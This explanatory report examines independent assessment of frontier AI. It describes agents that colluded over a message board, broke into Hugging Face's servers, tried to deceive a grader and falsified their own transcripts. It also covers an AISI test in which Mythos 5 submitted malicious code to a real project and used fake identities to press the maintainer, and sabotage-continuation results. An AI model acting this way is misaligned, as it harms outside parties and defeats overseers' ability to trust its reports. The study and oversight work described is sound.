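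The evidence about motive came from real incidents, including some that the companies had privately reported to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR concluded that the companies' monitoring caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and was not fully dependable.

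METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken substantially within months.

This added to what the developers had concluded, since each could assess only its own agents. But METR gave up part of the advantage of seeing four companies at once. It let them redact or anonymise information about themselves, and says it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR did not say which of the four had the weakest precautions, which a customer, an insurer or a legislator would want to know.

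Some of the evidence also depended on the companies' own statements. METR thought people could learn a good deal from an agent's written reasoning, partly because the developers said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR tested part of this view itself by measuring how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, but it could not test what the companies had intended.

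### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, agents at one of the four companies organised an attack that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI was testing released and unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were probably impossible. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

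Agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software service since May, during earlier training runs. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had created a new message board and reached the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

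OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, powered the rest.

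Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to join. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did so.

The outsiders differed from OpenAI on why the agents attacked. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read in the paper describing ExploitGym that a grader would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it.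 OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

An agent that studies a grader in order to fool it is a bigger problem than one that steals the answers to a single test, because it threatens testing in general, including tests run by outside assessors.

The evidence for this correction is good but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When asked to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. In its August account, OpenAI also discussed the agents' preoccupation with the grader but still called looking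 up solutions a primary driver, so the two accounts now differ mostly in emphasis.

### What the extra days revealed

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more and received about 200. After a second visit they warned that these probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis with a larger sample and put the share at about 30%. It then invited them back for a third visit, in mid-August, and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

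The larger collection changed the findings. METR reports that the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the grader, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they would have published a report on the incident without knowing that some transcripts were partly false.

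They also checked whether the final collection was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search for who wrote them. The search traced 99 to agents in the collection, which gives 95% confidence that agents in the collection wrote at least 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the collection held only a little over 90% of the activity. Outside assessors can rarely estimate how much is missing from a developer's records, but here they could compare the transcripts with the message board.

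The three investigators had six days and could not have read all the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

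The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but doubted they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". The magazine concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study".

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figures for the size of the message board and the number of agents using it come largely from simple text searches, which another researcher with the same data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the claims about motive depend on labels that GPT-5.6 Sol assigned. The investigators said they were less sure of their understanding of this incident than they would be of a simpler one that people could examine by hand. But people alone could not have done the work in the time available, and the alternative was to rely on OpenAI's account.

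### Questions that nobody outside examined

The investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's conduct, including the effectiveness of its safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans for preventing another. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI's technical report shows how much was left out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in happened two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance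 of the message board at the time.

This is a frank admission, but the account comes only from OpenAI. California's attorney general alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and that it connected this with the break-in the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed login details. METR and Redwood can't help settle the dispute, and they didn't study the days after 13 July, when agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

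Agreement between the two August reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI read the outsiders' drafts and drew on their work for its own report. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Hugging Face provides a better check on some points because it had its own records of the attack. The date it gives for cutting off the agents matches the transcripts.

### The companies that volunteered

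Developers agreed to every one of these assessments, which limits what the results can show about the industry. xAI did not take part in the Frontier Risk Report. Because METR allowed companies to withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth developer began the process and dropped out after seeing its results. It is safest to read the findings as describing the companies most willing to be assessed.

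Assessors who depend on invitations also have to consider whether they will be invited again. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. This influenced their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming, and the extra visits support this, since OpenAI could have limited them to two days and 80 transcripts. If the company had been less cooperative, the report would have been less detailed and probably less embarrassing for it.

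Even though OpenAI cooperated, the investigators had to take its word for some facts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the days before it rebuilt the software service. The investigators saw one transcript from that period. They could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that no outsider could rerun the model to see whether it would behave the same way.

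Most of these pressures favour the developer. Companies with more to hide can decline to take part, those that take part supply the evidence, and assessors have reason to stay on good terms with them. METR's favourable conclusions therefore deserve some caution. Its unfavourable ones, such as its rejection of Anthropic's argument in May, are more convincing because METR had reasons to avoid them.

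## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor can gain money as well as access by staying on good terms with a developer. If it charges for its work, it hopes for another contract, and the developer decides whether to offer one after reading the first report. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An outside assessor in this position may be lenient even if it has all the records it needs.

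### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor finds a serious problem and expects to lose the client if it publishes. Keeping quiet would save the fees, but the truth might come out later and cost the assessor its other clients, its reputation or its licence. Conscience aside, honesty pays when

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > fees at stake

For example, if an assessor has $2 million of fees at stake and a 5% chance of exposure, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost it more than $40 million (2 ÷ 0.05). Few small non-profits have that much to lose. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the threshold would fall to $4 million. A reformer can therefore reduce the money that depends on pleasing the client, make exposure more likely, or increase what exposure costs the assessor.

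The assessor also has future contracts and any other business with the developer at stake. Even a flat fee, paid whatever the assessor finds, leaves next year's fee at risk. The assessor's employees have their own financial interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the developer he is evaluating, at four times his salary. If he earned $200,000 a year, three years in the new job would bring him personally an extra $1.8 million, nearly as much as the whole fee in the example.

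An assessor that charges nothing, as METR does, still has its access at stake, which is harder to price than a fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when these incentives change. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Auditors needed a certificate from the state regulator, which could withdraw it for false reporting, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

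Plants often paid less for an audit report than the required measurements would have cost. They said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. They made four changes:

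- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

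Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so better auditors didn't cause the improvement. Most of the false reporting disappeared once it was no longer profitable, whatever biases the auditors had. This partly answers psychologists who have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

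The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, and the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones, so accurate audits changed the behaviour of the plants that had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

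These results fit the simple model. With random assignment and central payment, auditors no longer lost fees by upsetting a plant's managers, and the repeat measurements made them much more likely to be caught. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, engineers had an 89% chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.8^10). But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

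Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise repeat measurement there, which suggests that checking has some effect even when the client still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues treat both findings as weaker evidence than the main result. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

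An AI assessor's work is harder to check than a pollution auditor's, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney but nobody can measure whether "catastrophic risk is low". If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year and an assessor wrongly called it negligible, there would be a 99% chance that no catastrophe exposed the mistake that year. Repeat checks can only cover narrower claims, such as whether the assessor ran the tests it described, read the transcripts it cited and reported the gaps it found.

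Those narrower claims are easier to recheck for AI than for pollution, because a second assessor can run the same tests on the same saved version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Whoever supervises the assessors could also plant a fault and see whether they report it, much as the economist David Rahman proposed in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues discuss.

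Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from than frontier AI does. The 42 audit firms in the study's first year did much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Many AI assessors specialise in one subject, so a random draw might send a biology expert to investigate sabotage. The law also required Gujarat's plants to be audited, yet around 30% of them filed no audit in a typical year.

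### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest for longer and with much larger sums. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. The fees could reach $100 million a year, according to a memo on the meeting. Soon afterwards, the firm took Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, off Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the company had complained about him.

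Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The simple model predicts this badly if it treats Andersen as a single decision-maker. The firm had worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in its last full year. Risking that revenue through leniency to protect even $100 million in fees would have made sense only if the chance of exposure was below about 1%. But the partners who handled Enron made many of the decisions, and their careers depended heavily on that one client. The risk to a large, respected firm may not restrain an employee whose bonus depends on the client.

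Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. A compulsory levy, mostly on those companies, pays for the PCAOB. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years.

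The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Lead partners have to hand over to a colleague after five years, and independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor. A company has to find a new auditor if it gives a top finance job to someone who worked on its audit within the past year. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen recommended making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

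There is fairly good evidence that inspection helped. Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not, among auditors of US-listed foreign companies. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Neither study counts frauds prevented, which would be the most useful measure but is almost impossible to obtain.

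Inspection hasn't made financial audits uniformly good. In 2023, staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reviewed a sample of audits and found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of them. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board partly targets audits it considers risky, but 46% is still high for an industry that has had outside inspectors for two decades.

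Auditors can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from current and recently departed employees of the board, some of whom KPMG had hired. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An auditor that knows which files the inspectors will open can fix those and neglect the rest, so the selection has to stay secret. Gujarat's engineers arrived unannounced for the same reason.

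### How AI assessors support themselves

No body inspects AI assessors the way the PCAOB inspects financial auditors, and nobody has settled who should pay them. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Most assessors rely on some mix of donations and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

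AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it offered to pay for its own embedded work at Anthropic. The same policy rules out a fee for its project at OpenAI. METR relies on donors, who have included the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy philanthropists. It has also used free model access and computing credits from developers.

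Refusing fees removes the most obvious reason for leniency, but critics now object to the donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The policy AFP describes would still allow gifts from investors and ordinary employees, some of whom could lose money if METR published something damaging. Donors may also create pressure for harsher findings. People who give to AI safety groups often think AI is very dangerous, so an assessor that kept finding low risk might struggle to raise money from them.

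Donations are also small compared with what developers spend. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage's think tank, develops auditing standards but does not conduct audits. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives.

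Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says it chose this arrangement because of the urgency, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

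Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help corporate customers adopt Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training. A report that frightened customers away from Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both developers gives Accenture less reason to favour either one, but it also strengthens its interest in reassuring customers about AI in general.

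Anthropic announced the evaluation plan on 18 September 2026, the same day that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says embedded assessors should not have other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture appears to fail. It also says developers should not own or govern an assessor, or make its pay depend on its findings. It doesn't forbid ordinary fees, so an assessor could meet all these conditions and still need the developer to renew its contract.

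Unlike the non-profits, Accenture has enough staff to work at several developers at once. Its agreement with Anthropic isn't exclusive, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can assess other developers and Anthropic can invite other assessors. This will be useful if someone else checks Accenture's work, or if METR examines the same questions and says where it disagrees.

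### The people who change sides

Money also influences assessors through their careers. Kahn reports that people who can assess frontier models often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would assess. Many have worked for a developer. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, and Page Hedley, who runs a group called Guidelight, once advised the company on policy and ethics.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that such moves, together with shared donors, have tied much of the AI Evaluator Forum to the industry. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues list Dattani, a co-author, as affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company.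 If a few people help run several assessors, agreement between two of those assessors is weaker evidence, though these connections don't prove that anyone has softened a finding.

In December 2025 the forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist. Before AEF-1, each assessor negotiated with developers based on its own idea of what independence required.

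Bak-Coleman has found several gaps in the standard. Its check on employment does not cover people who recently worked for the developer, once consulted for it or are considering a job offer from it. Assessors must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is also lax about family and friends, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

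The forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few lines to the checklist. But Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and no checklist for assessors could solve that problem. An assessor can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. Only a developer, or a law that binds developers, can guarantee that access will continue after a bad report.

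The White House accord asks developers to use independent auditors or evaluators but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor could also help design a developer's safety controls and then, under the accord, certify that they work. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

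### What each remedy would cost

Most proposed remedies target one part of the simple model, and each has a serious cost.

| Remedy | How it discourages leniency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Developers pay into a common fund instead of paying their own assessor | Whoever runs the fund gains power over which questions get studied |
| Assignment by a third party | A developer can't reward a kind assessor by hiring it again | Newcomers need time to learn a company's systems, and may lack the right expertise |
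| Accreditation | A dishonest assessor can lose its licence | Paperwork favours large firms and can turn audits into box-ticking |
| Cooling-off period | Staff can't move quickly to or from a developer | It shrinks an already small pool of experts |
| Insurer as client | The assessor works for someone who loses money if it understates the risk | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover |

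A levy wouldn't need to be large. For example, a 0.1% levy on a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, almost four times what AVERI wanted for its first two years. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. That would probably be quick to set up, but an industry body answers to its members, who might fund plenty of work on biological weapons risks and very little on whether managers listen to their safety staff. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this danger, and so would making contributions compulsory, so that developers couldn't threaten to withdraw them.

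A levy and random assignment of assessors would have to be used together. Under a levy alone, developers could still choose their assessor and send the bill to the fund, so assessors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues similarly thought that central payment in Gujarat would have done little without random assignment.

Assigning assessors is difficult while so few groups can do the work. Choosing by lottery makes little difference when only two or three assessors are qualified, and a developer might reasonably object to one with weak security. Yearly rotation would also waste effort, because METR or Transluce might need months to learn how a company stores its logs and trains its models. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. An outside body could assign an assessor for, say, three years and let the developer object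 only on stated grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. The assessor could then publish an unfavorable report in its first year without losing the assignment.

Accreditation has broad support. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Some American proposals would have states keep registers of approved auditors.

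Every auditor in the Gujarat study held a certificate, including those who invented their readings. A licence deters false reporting only if somebody checks the auditor's work and is willing to revoke the licence. Accredited auditors can also do careful work on the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. AI assessment is so new that rigid accreditation criteria could be out of date before the first auditors qualify.

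Cooling-off periods would directly address the job offer Bak-Coleman imagines. Brundage and colleagues want them both for assessors joining a developer they have judged and for developers' employees becoming assessors of a former employer. Such periods can exclude people who know a developer well, as Brundage's own career illustrates. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and announced AVERI fifteen months later. Had AVERI conducted audits, a two-year rule would have kept him from auditing OpenAI then, though few outsiders know the company as well. A sensible compromise would let former employees advise an assessment of their old company but not lead it or sign its conclusions. The rule against joining a developer after assessing it could be stricter, since the prospect of a well-paid job gives assessors a financial reason to be lenient.

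Insurers have a different advantage, because a lenient assessment could cost them money. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

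Some insurers have already started. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards for AI systems, and Desai describes a joint scheme with the American accountants' professional body that combines a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents every quarter. But insurers are better placed to judge ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, than sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $50 billion. The insurer also has little reason to study dangers its policy excludes, and it can keep a worrying report to itself and raise the premium.

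For those larger risks, a levy combined with outside assignment of assessors and surprise re-checks comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Developers could try this without waiting for a law. Anthropic already says funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. It could put part of its promised $1 billion into a fund it doesn't control and let that fund choose the next assessor.

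## What state testing institutes do

State testing institutes are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test AI models, so they don't lose a client when they write an unfavourable report. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements with developers.

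### From agreement to report

CAISI's predecessor made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models. Its agreements now cover xAI, which had not taken part in METR's exercise with four developers earlier in the year.

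Once an agreement is in place, the developer supplies a model, often an early snapshot that differs from the version customers will get, which can affect the results. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance would give the later version a lead this large more than 10% of the time even if the two were equally capable.

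Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and AISI can switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. The results then apply to a more dangerous system than the one the public can use.

AISI runs its tests on isolated virtual machines in its own research environment. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can use information about weapons or foreign hackers that they could not share with a private assessor. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

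The institutes can share their findings with the developer and other officials without publishing them. According to Axios, CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But its May announcement gave only the total number of its evaluations, without listing the models or the results. AISI publishes much more, including comparisons between developers.

### Flaws that developers fixed

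When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing with developers helped find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems came into wide use, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The companies had given examples that September. Anthropic, for instance, had let CAISI and AISI test prototypes of its filters before deploying them. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request, and Anthropic redesigned the filters' architecture instead of only patching that vulnerability.

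OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. An attacker who exploited them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, though customers were already using the product.

Developers' safeguards have improved since AISI began testing them. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers were also working on the safeguards themselves, so the improvement is not all due to AISI.

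AISI also tests for sabotage, which bears on the claim that a developer's models "have not tried to work against us during internal use". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In a related test, AISI gave models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. It reports that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview also frequently tried to disguise what it was doing.

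These percentages don't measure how often a model would start sabotage by itself. AISI also acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of succeeding, which the current method might miss.

AISI gives the same tests to models from several developers, so its results are easier to compare than scores the companies choose for themselves. On a set of expert-level hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news. The scores are too close to show much about which model is more dangerous, but they do show that two competitors had reached a similar level. AISI gains no sales from either result. METR had tried not to invite comparisons between developers' models in its Frontier Risk Report.

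### The July 2026 incident

Outside testing can itself endanger people. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to get into a network and retrieve a piece of protected data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none from the other five models, which had 44 runs between them.

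In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not escaped. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the problem sooner, but AISI had none.

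AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote "It happened again" two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

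AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would cause harm. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

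The model often concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated. This was true in the recreated test, but the model's arguments for it were invalid, and it never used invalid arguments to conclude that the targets were real. AISI called this "motivated reasoning" because the mistakes consistently favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Otherwise a developer could use that excuse to dismiss many of its worst test results.

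Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that AISI had disabled the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models, such as Fable 5. The company also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

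The company had some interest in blaming the test conditions and AISI in blaming the model, yet both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, which makes that finding more credible. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

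AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it promised monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In August it said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the two were still discussing the scope. Until there is an independent review, AISI is the main source on its own mistakes, much as OpenAI is the main source on its own conduct in the Hugging Face case.

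### The hardest simulated network

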